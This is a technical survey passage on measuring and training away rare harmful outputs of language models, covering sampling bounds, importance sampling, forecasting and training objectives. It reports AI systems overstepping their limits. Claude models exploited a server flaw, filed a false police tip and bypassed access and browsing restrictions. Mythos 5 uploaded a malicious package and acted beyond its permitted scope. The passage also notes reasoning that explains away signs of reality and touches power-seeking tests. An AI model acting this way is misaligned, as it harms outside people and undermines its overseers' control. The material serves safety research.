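A request counts toward these percentages if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so they don't mean that Llama-3.1-8B answers harmfully anywhere near 74% of the time. The comparison also changes both the number of answers and the decoding method. Greedy decoding suppresses rare tokens, so even a single answer at temperature 1 might be harmful more often than the greedy one. But the share of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as Angell and colleagues drew more samples, which a change of decoding method can't explain.

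Errors by the judge are a more serious concern. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in every 10,000, about 63% of requests would show a "harmful" answer through these errors alone. An error rate of about one in 50,000 would account for all of Olmo-3-7B's 17.9%, which limits how high the rate could be on that model. The same rate would explain only a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, but the judge may misread one model's replies more often than another's.

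If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer, someone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal. But someone who wants the harmful answer can automate the request, and 10,000 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. A lower probability means that such a person needs more tries. A developer can limit repeated requests to a hosted model, but not to an open model that people run on their own computers.

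The experiment does not show which training objective leaves the thinnest tail of harmful answers, because Angell and colleagues did not measure the models before safety training or compare versions that differed only in their objective. Olmo-3-7B gave harmful answers to the fewest requests, and the Instruct model in that family kept only about a third of its base model's diversity in the stage-by-stage measurements described earlier. This fits the idea that concentrating a model's answers suppresses harmful ones, but the five models also differ in size, data and developer. All five are small by current standards, none of them reasons before answering, and each request was a single message.

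### Rare answers and untested prompts

So far, "hidden" harm has meant a harmful answer that is rare among the answers to a prompt that testers already have. Such an answer has a low elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows a given behaviour. Harm with a high elicitation probability can also stay hidden if nobody has tested the prompts that produce it.

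Harmful answers can be spread evenly across all prompts or concentrated on a few, with the same overall rate. Suppose one model answers harmfully once in a million tries on every prompt, and another does so 80% of the time on one prompt in 800,000 and never on the rest. Each gives about 1,000 harmful answers in a billion conversations. A tester who sampled any prompt about three million times would have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer from the first model. The second model would never give one on ordinary prompts, however often the tester repeated them, but two tries on an affected prompt would have a 96% chance of producing one.

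The target formulas describe how rare harmful answers are among the responses to a single prompt, and they apply only to prompts included in training. On a prompt unlike any of these, the policy's behaviour depends on how it generalises, so a target of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ on the training prompts does not guarantee that harmful answers will be rare there.

A small change of wording can turn a rare harmful answer into a common one. Angell and colleagues used another language model to reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models being tested. They then estimated the probability that each wording would elicit a harmful answer, using a method that needs far fewer samples than direct counting. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 1.1 million with the original wording and 19% with the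 most dangerous of the 25 rewordings. On the same question, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

These figures overstate the effect of a typical rewording because they come from the worst of 25. They are also estimates, although ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers in fewer tries. In the Phi-4 example, a tester who drew 10,000 answers to the original question would have less than a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one, while a tester who drew one answer to each of the 25 rewordings would have at least a 19% chance.

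### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents meet far more kinds of situations than a benchmark can contain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unrequested actions on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a web-browsing tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

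In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the seemingly harmless task of making up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that one page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that in July the model filled in the site's form to say that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it in October, when Anthropic told them.

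The same instructions would have been harmless on most webpages, and a tester could have repeated them thousands of times on a shopping site without learning how the model would treat a police form. A single false tip doesn't reveal the elicitation probability, and the model might submit such a form every time or only occasionally. Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. If that description is right, tasks that the model can't finish within the rules are a general trigger that testers can look for.

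For the more serious break-ins in the previous section, Anthropic did estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Its September 2026 assessment covers four incidents, all during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it.

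A search of about 481 million transcripts found these four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others as serious. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so the rate of about one in 69 million doesn't show how likely the behaviour is when the opportunity arises. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to in roughly 30%.

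Anthropic's audits before release had not detected the problem. Its testers had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. A few runs of such an exercise would have exposed the problem. The 80% figure comes from a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about how far it applies to real systems. It also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where the model isn't told to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are running.

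The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise outside a simulation, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one such action.

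In the same situation, a model's behaviour can still vary by chance. In one of the four incidents in the September assessment, an internal research model attacked outside systems, then realised that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually continued its attack. The original run therefore ended unusually well, and its transcript alone would suggest that the model stops itself more reliably than it does.

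None of these incidents is evidence that mode-seeking objectives cause harmful behaviour. Establishing that would require testing models that differ only in their training objective in the same situations. Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model's tendency to explain away signs that it was on the real internet, and found no single root cause. Similar reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning. If the reward had been reinforcing it, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it did not. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning made it less common on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training, which suggests that the choice of training situations is at least part of the remedy.

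## Estimating harm too rare to appear in tests

Reward training can make harmful answers so rare that an ordinary test finds none. A tester who sees no failures can still calculate an upper limit for the failure rate, and newer methods can estimate rates far too low to measure by counting failures. All these methods can give too low a figure if testing misses a kind of failure or if future prompts differ from the tested ones.

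### The limit that a clean test sets

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each sample, and a tester draws n independent samples. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. A tester who sees no failures can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, meaning that a model with a higher rate would show no failures less than 5% of the time.

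| Samples with no failures | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The table shows how high the rate could be, but the actual rate may be lower. A model that fails once in 100,000 samples and a model that fails once in a billion would each pass a 1,000-sample test at least 99% of the time. In a billion queries, the first would fail about 10,000 times and the second about once. A clean test therefore can't show whether training has almost eliminated a behaviour or only made it too rare to notice.

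The samples also have to be independent draws from the prompts that matter. If a tester collects 1,000 samples by running ten prompts 100 times each, the result is weak evidence about other prompts. Even if none of the ten produces a failure, the model could still fail every time on up to 26% of prompts. The limit also covers only failures that the judge recognises.

Measuring a small rate takes many more samples than putting an upper limit on it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that direct counting would need about 100 billion samples to measure a rate of one in a billion with a relative standard error of 10%.

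### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling is a standard statistical way to reduce this cost. The tester draws answers from a second model that fails more often, then gives each harmful answer a weight that corrects for the difference:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, p(y) is the probability of answer y under the model being tested, and q(y) is its probability under the second model. The term h(y) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not.

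Suppose the tested model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the second model gives it 20% of the time. Among 500 answers from the second model, about 100 will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. If the tester instead drew 500 answers from the tested model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

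In practice, harmful answers take many forms, each with its own weight. The weight of a long answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences can multiply into a large one. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 17,000. The second model should therefore behave as much like the tested model as possible, except that it fails more often.

Angell and colleagues built deliberately less safe versions of the five open models from their repeated-sampling experiment and used them to estimate how often the original models failed on the same 313 harmful requests. The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts in two of the models, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour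 was rarest.

The evidence is weaker for very low rates. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, but one harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. They also excluded requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, although testers need the method most for those requests. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

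Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the estimator separately while developing a rival method. Their first task used a very small story-writing model that produced 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000. Over 40 runs, the estimator's average was 1.67 per 100,000, about 35% too high, and the estimated rate was zero in 11% of runs. Direct sampling with the same number of samples, 14,336, would have given an estimate of zero about 84% of the time.

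The estimator was less accurate on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. On average, its estimates were 31% and 44% too low for two categories of harm, and more than twice the reference rate for a third. But this was not a demanding test of rare-event estimation. The reference rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, and direct sampling works well at the upper end of that range. The second model also produced harmful answers about as rarely as the original, so importance sampling had little advantage over direct sampling.

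### Missing a whole kind of failure

The importance-sampling formula is correct on average as long as the second model gives some probability to every harmful answer that the tested model might give. Angell and colleagues express this as a requirement that the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q), be finite. But a second model can meet the requirement and still make one kind of failure so unlikely that a tester never sees it. Suppose the tested model can fail in two ways:

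| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the tested model | 2 in 100,000 | 8 in 100,000 |
| Probability under the second model | 20% | 1 in a million |
| Weight of each sample | 0.0001 | 80 |

The true failure rate is 10 in 100,000. A run of 500 samples from the second model will contain about 100 examples of A and almost certainly none of B, so the estimate will be about 2 in 100,000. About one run in 2,000 will include an example of B, whose weight of 80 will raise the estimate to 16%. The average estimate over all possible runs equals the true rate, but 99.95% of runs give an estimate that is about a fifth of the true rate.

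Testers would see no warning in a typical run, because they usually look for a few samples with enormous weights, and here all the harmful samples have the same small weight. Yang and colleagues point out that testers can't use the weights of observed failures to confirm that the second model covers the unobserved ones.

Mode-seeking behaviour is therefore a serious problem in a search for failures, because a second model rewarded only for failing often can concentrate on whichever failure is easiest to produce. When Yang and colleagues trained second models with too little restraint, the models collapsed onto a few ways of producing the target event, and the estimates were far too low. Finding one way to make a model fail is enough to show that it can fail, but estimating how often it fails requires finding all the common ways.

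Forward KL divergence penalises this gap much more than reverse KL does. Among the harmful answers in the example, reverse KL from the second model to the tested one is 1.6 nats, and it would barely change if the second model dropped B completely. Forward KL is 9.3 nats and would grow without limit as the second model's probability of B approached zero. Angell and colleagues choose their second model by minimising an estimate of forward KL, which should favour coverage. But they calculate the estimate from harmful answers they have already sampled, so it can't account for a kind of failure that has never appeared.

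Yang and colleagues use a reverse-KL penalty instead because it is easier to estimate from a batch of the second model's samples. Measures that heavily penalise missing failures depend mostly on answers that the second model hardly ever gives, so such a batch will usually make coverage look much better than it is. Penalising reverse KL also limits how far the second model can concentrate on a few failures. In theory, a flexible second model would still reach an optimum that includes every failure in the right proportion, but Yang and colleagues warn that the penalty can't recover a kind of failure that the search ignores from the start.

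They tested their method on events simple enough for them to calculate the true probability, such as whether a particular word appears in a short text. They used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, direct sampling needed more than 800 times as much computation as their method, even counting the computation used to train the second model. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for GPT-2's rarest events typically fell within a factor of 15 of the true probability.

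Events that could happen in more ways were harder to estimate. For one set of three words, the method cut the number of samples 2,090-fold when the words had to appear in a fixed order, but only 196-fold when any order counted and the second model had to cover them all. Harmful behaviour can vary far more than the order of three words, so these results don't show that the method would work as well for harm.

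An estimate can also be too low if a developer widens the definition of harm after collecting the samples. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate in one test from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused samples from Angell and colleagues' estimator, the new estimate was 58% too low. The second model had favored the most toxic stories, so the samples included too few of the milder ones that now counted.

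Their own method doesn't use a second model. It starts many answers from the tested model and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful, then copies answers in rare groups and discards some in common ones. Each answer has a weight, and the method adjusts these weights to keep each group's total the same. If it replaces one unfinished answer with ten copies, each copy gets a tenth of the original weight. The final estimate is the combined weight of the answers that turned out harmful.

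When Liu and colleagues widened the definition, the better versions of this method were off by 1% to 2%. The estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups the answers, but bad grouping makes any single run unreliable. With random groups, 91% of runs on the first story task found no toxic stories. The versions that worked best grouped answers using the model's internal activity, which outside testers can't see in most commercial models.

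### One request, many wordings

A precise estimate of the risk from one prompt may be far off for the same request in different words. In the earlier Phi-4 example, one of Angell and colleagues' 25 rewordings raised the estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. Even if the other 24 carried no risk, the average over all 26 versions would be 0.7%, so a tester who relied on the original wording would underestimate it by a factor of at least 7,000.

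An estimate of zero can be equally misleading. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero with the original wording and 14% with the most dangerous rewording. The zero means only that the judge counted none of the sampled answers as harmful.

To check the rewording estimates, Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and drew 100 new answers directly from each model for both the original and the most dangerous wording of each request. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

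| Model | Original wording | Most dangerous rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Because the rewordings weren't designed to trick the models, ordinary users might produce similar ones by chance.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Because risk varies so much between prompts, a few of them can cause a large share of the harm in a deployment. A test with 1,000 prompts probably won't include the worst of the next million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous those unseen prompts will be from each tested prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if none has produced one yet.

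Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of test prompts that score at least ψ. The slope a is negative because high scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, which gives the score expected for the worst of n prompts: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert the score back to a probability.

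To see how this works, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. (Two points are enough to draw the line here, though the real method uses ten.) Between these points, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

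| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores. They support this assumption by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, but they don't prove it, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

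For the main test, they used a language model to generate 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They forecast risks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained versions of both. These 2024 models are now several generations old. To save computation, in most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of sampling answers and judging them.

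Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 samples, made from 900 samples, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings for forecasting the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. For the average to be that large, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of more than 3,000.

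Larger test sets helped, and the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time and had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. For a safety test, a forecast that is somewhat too high is usually better than one that is too low.

The method did better in a smaller but more realistic test. Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. The method's forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, it also correctly predicted whether any prompt would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

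Another test covered misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between two actions. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned action under any of these prompts were off by an average of five percentage points. But the model might act differently when it has tools and no list of options.

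A deployment can produce harm even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. If a million prompts a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will give one harmful answer a day on average. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues' estimator could make such forecasts more realistic because it measures how often a model gives any harmful answer, not just one fixed sentence. They used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The test was fairly easy, though, because they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request would usually have ended up on both sides. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings more than for new topics.

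### Models seen only through their outputs

Importance sampling needs the probability that the tested model gives each answer, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-part method, RARETRAP, that needs only the answers. It estimates how often a randomly chosen prompt leads to an extreme response.

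To define the prompts, RARETRAP first turns random numbers into 40-token strings using a separate open model's vocabulary. Most of the strings are not natural requests, but the method draws them in an exact and repeatable way.

The second part breaks one rare event into several more common ones. The tester sends 1,000 prompts, scores the answers for severity and keeps the top 100. The tester then makes small random changes to those prompts and accepts each new prompt only if its answer still scores above the cutoff for the top 100. After 900 more queries, the tester has a set of prompts that represents the most severe tenth of the original distribution, and can then find the top tenth of that set in the same way. Each completed round multiplies the probability by 0.1.

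Eshra and colleagues used answer length as one measure of severity. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cutoff rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. About 34% of the prompts in the last set led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.34, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of those cases, hidden reasoning used up the token allowance and the model returned no visible text.

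These experiments measured excessive length and, in ten open models, repetition. Both waste computing power, but neither is harmful content. Length suits the method unusually well because it increases gradually, so a tester can see that an 8,000-token answer is closer to the target than a 900-token one. Other failures may have no natural measure of partial progress, such as Yang and colleagues' example of an agent that deletes important data. RARETRAP could also miss failures that occur without milder versions first, since it keeps only prompts that already score highly.

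The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. When Eshra and colleagues switched the vocabulary used to build the prompts, one Nemotron model's estimated probability of an overlong answer fell from 55% to 0.9%. Across the open models, such switches changed estimates by up to a factor of about 100. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, another sign that they were far from ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

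### What the methods assume about future prompts

A tester who uses any of these results to make a prediction has to assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. The 3/n limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples. Importance sampling gives a rate for the prompts it used, and Jones and colleagues explicitly assume the same distribution for test and deployment prompts. Their forecasts also assume that the straight line continues beyond the data. They checked this only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries a day.

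A model can become more dangerous without changing if the prompts it receives change. Suppose it gives harmful answers 20% of the time to one unusual type of prompt and never to any other. If that type makes up one prompt in 100,000, the overall failure rate is two in a million. If a new product feature raises that share to one in 1,000, the failure rate rises to 200 in a million. Attackers can deliberately cause a similar shift by finding and sharing prompts that produce harmful answers.

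Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a similar method that OpenAI has tried. A new model continues a random sample of real conversations, and the developer counts how often it misbehaves. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, this estimated the rate in actual use better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused larger errors than changes in the conversations, which is encouraging for using past prompts in ordinary chat.

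The simulation relies on direct counting, however, so it is less precise for rarer behaviour. A developer could combine the approaches by taking prompts from real conversations, estimating each one's elicitation probability with importance sampling, and extrapolating to a larger number of prompts. Angell and colleagues regard estimates for realistic everyday prompts as a valuable next step. But prompts taken from past conversations would leave out situations that have never come up.

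## Training that widens coverage or suppresses rare harm

A model's rare answers can include an unusual but correct proof, a minority opinion and instructions for making a weapon. Some training methods are designed to keep the useful rare answers, and others to remove the harmful ones. Researchers have mostly developed these methods separately, so a method that works as intended may also affect other rare answers in ways nobody has measured.

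### Replaying the model's own correct answers

RLVR often makes a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 16. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, try to prevent this by training the model to keep giving its original correct answers. Their method, DPH-RL, has four steps:

1. Before training, sample eight answers to each problem from the reference model and check them.
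2. Set aside the problems that the model nearly always solves (at least six times out of eight for Llama, seven for Qwen). Draw one more answer to each, and keep the problem in this set only if that answer is correct.
3. On all the other problems, train with the reward and no KL penalty.
4. On the problems set aside, ignore the reward and minimise the forward KL from the reference model, using the stored correct answers.

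Step 4 is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier successes. A second version replaces forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on database queries. Bird contains questions like those in training, and Spider is a different set of database questions. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

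| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

With 16 attempts on Bird, the reverse-KL penalty did as well as forward KL, and every trained model solved fewer problems than the original. DPH-RL's advantage appears on tasks unlike the training data, so the method seems to prevent forgetting more than it widens the range of answers to a given question. However, Li and colleagues report that the forward-KL model wrote solutions in several styles, while the reverse-KL model used only one.

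DPH-RL also changes more than the direction of the divergence, because it treats easy and hard problems differently and replays only correct answers. When the researchers applied both the reward and the JS term to all 8,958 training problems, the model solved 76.6% of Bird problems within 16 attempts, more than the original model, but only 57.4% in one attempt, fewer than with GRPO.

### Matching a target within each group

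*Beyond Mode Collapse* presents DMPO, a method that adds a second term to GRPO. Within each group of sampled answers, every answer gets a target share proportional to exp(reward/τ), where τ is a temperature. The term penalises the squared differences between these targets and the shares the policy currently gives the answers. The paper describes this as an approximation to forward KL, and uses squared error because the gradient of forward KL can become extremely large.

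A policy that matches DMPO's target shares can still strongly favor the best answer. At τ = 1, which is within the range that worked best, three answers with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 have target shares of 44%, 40% and 16%. But DMPO computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. To match the target, the best two answers must differ by 0.1 nats per token. If both are 200 tokens long, the total difference is 20 nats, which makes the better answer about 485 million times as likely as the other.

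The target for 200-token answers is therefore as sharp as one with β = 0.005 and no reference model. Because of this averaging, the paper's claim that a perfect match would make the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(reward/τ) holds only for one-token answers. The added term should still help when two answers of similar length earn the same reward, because it pulls their probabilities back together, counteracting the drift described earlier.

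The experiments used optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, where few of the many valid answers are good. Models with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.9% of a standard solver's quality with DMPO and 40.1% with GRPO. On problems presented as images, they averaged 43.1% with DMPO, 38.4% with GRPO, and 38.5% with the new term without GRPO. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

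These results show better answers but don't establish that the answers are more varied. The DMPO policy ended with lower entropy than the GRPO policy. The paper describes this as "structured diversity", but the sharpness of the target is a simpler explanation.

### One model with numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a single model to handle both requests that call for one answer, such as a date of birth, and requests that call for several, such as story ideas. Its method, MODA, adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the model's instructions and rewards the model for replying differently to the same prompt in each of six numbered roles. If a developer leaves the line out, the model replies in its standard mode.

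Each reply earns a reward for quality and can earn another for diversity, which depends on how far its embedding lies from the nearest of the other five replies. To qualify for the diversity reward, a reply has to score above a threshold based on five replies from the original model:

threshold = lowest score + a · (highest score − average score)

If those five replies score 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10 and a is 0.5, the threshold is 4, so a new reply can qualify even if it scores lower than four of the original five. Further penalties discourage replies that are too long, switch language or mention the role.

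After this training, 100 replies from Qwen3-8B to "Name a shade of blue" contained 40 different shades, up from 18. With the model's reasoning switched off, the average distance between replies in different roles rose from 0.132 to 0.482 on open-ended prompts held out from training. When the task was to propose research based on earlier papers, it rose only from 0.155 to 0.176.

Average accuracy in standard mode rose from 62.9% to 73.2% across seven benchmarks. With reasoning switched on, it rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

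The quality threshold was necessary. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most varied replies, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were in use. Adding role numbers without training was not enough either, since MODA's replies were 77% further apart than the replies this produced.

### A contrary result for reverse KL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL one for mathematical reasoning. On Qwen3-1.7B, with 16 attempts per problem, the reverse-KL model solved more problems on five of six benchmarks and averaged 52%, against 48% for forward KL. They suggest that forward KL kept the policy's entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. When they subtracted an estimate of the average future penalty, the gap shrank to 1.5 points, so its size depends on implementation details.

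Their main contribution is a different way to apply the penalty, called FRPO. GRPO usually penalises each token separately, but an early token also changes which tokens are likely to follow. FRPO therefore subtracts from each token's advantage

β · Σ ln[π(token)/π_ref(token)]

where the sum runs from that token to the end of the answer. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this reverse-KL method solved 45.2% of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition in 16 attempts. GRPO solved 22.0% with the usual penalty and 27.5% with none. The FRPO policy also kept more entropy than the one with the usual penalty. On a 4-billion-parameter model, though, the usual penalty did better on the same competition, with 50.9% against 42.2%.

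The conflict with DPH-RL is smaller than it looks, because the two papers apply forward KL differently. DPH-RL replays only correct answers from the reference model, so it can reliably restore correct answers that the policy has stopped giving. Yao and colleagues applied forward KL to the reference model's whole distribution, including its mistakes, and estimated it from the policy's own samples. Those samples will rarely include an answer that the policy has dropped, so this version does not reliably restore lost answers.

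### What wider coverage does to harmful answers

None of these four papers reports, among its main results, how often the trained models comply with harmful requests. The nearest test is MODA's use of TruthfulQA, which checks for common misconceptions, but it covers only the standard mode. *Forty Shades of Blue* warns that more varied replies could include more misleading or unsafe ones.

This is worth testing because a penalty that preserves the reference model's whole spread of answers treats a rare proof and a rare weapons recipe alike. In the earlier calculation, a forward-KL penalty with β = 0.1 left the probability of a harmful answer at about one in 1,100, even though the reward identified it perfectly.

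Replaying only approved answers avoids much of this problem, but the policy's safety then depends on how reliably the check catches harmful answers. DPH-RL checks whether an answer is correct, so using it for ordinary conversation would require a judge that recognises harm. Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous request harmfully 1% of the time, and a developer stores 100,000 of its answers. If the judge catches 99% of the 1,000 harmful ones, ten remain. A policy that matched the remaining answers exactly would give a harmful one about once in 10,000 tries. Making harmful answers a hundred times rarer would raise forward KL by only about 0.0004 nats, but training on the stored answers would not push the policy to do so.

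MODA could encourage harmful replies. If five roles refuse a dangerous request in similar words and the sixth complies, the harmful reply is the furthest from its nearest neighbour, so it receives the largest diversity reward if it passes the quality threshold. The only protection is a reward model that reliably gives such replies a low score. DMPO has less of this risk, but it compares only the answers in each sampled group, so it can't directly suppress harm too rare to appear there.

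The effect of a KL penalty also depends on its reference model. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) studies fine-tuning of a safety-trained model whose refusals the developer wants to keep. Attacks succeeded less often when the penalty covered only selected safety-related tokens than when it covered the whole vocabulary. A developer may therefore be able to preserve refusals while letting the rest of the distribution change.

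### Training on the worst outcomes

Ordinary reward training maximises an average, so many good answers can make up for a terrible one. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024) instead use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward of the worst share α of outcomes. They point out that limiting a model's expected harmfulness has the same weakness as maximising average reward, because very safe answers offset harmful ones.

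CVaR helps only if α is small enough for the failure in question. The table compares a model that always scores 0.85 with two models that normally score 1 but occasionally give an answer that scores −9.

| Model | Average reward | Worst 20% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always earns 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fails once in 100 answers | 0.90 | 0.50 | −9 |
| Fails once in 10,000 answers | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.90 |

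The worst-20% measure correctly rules out the model that fails once in 100 answers. But even the worst-1% measure ranks the model that fails once in 10,000 answers above the one that never fails.

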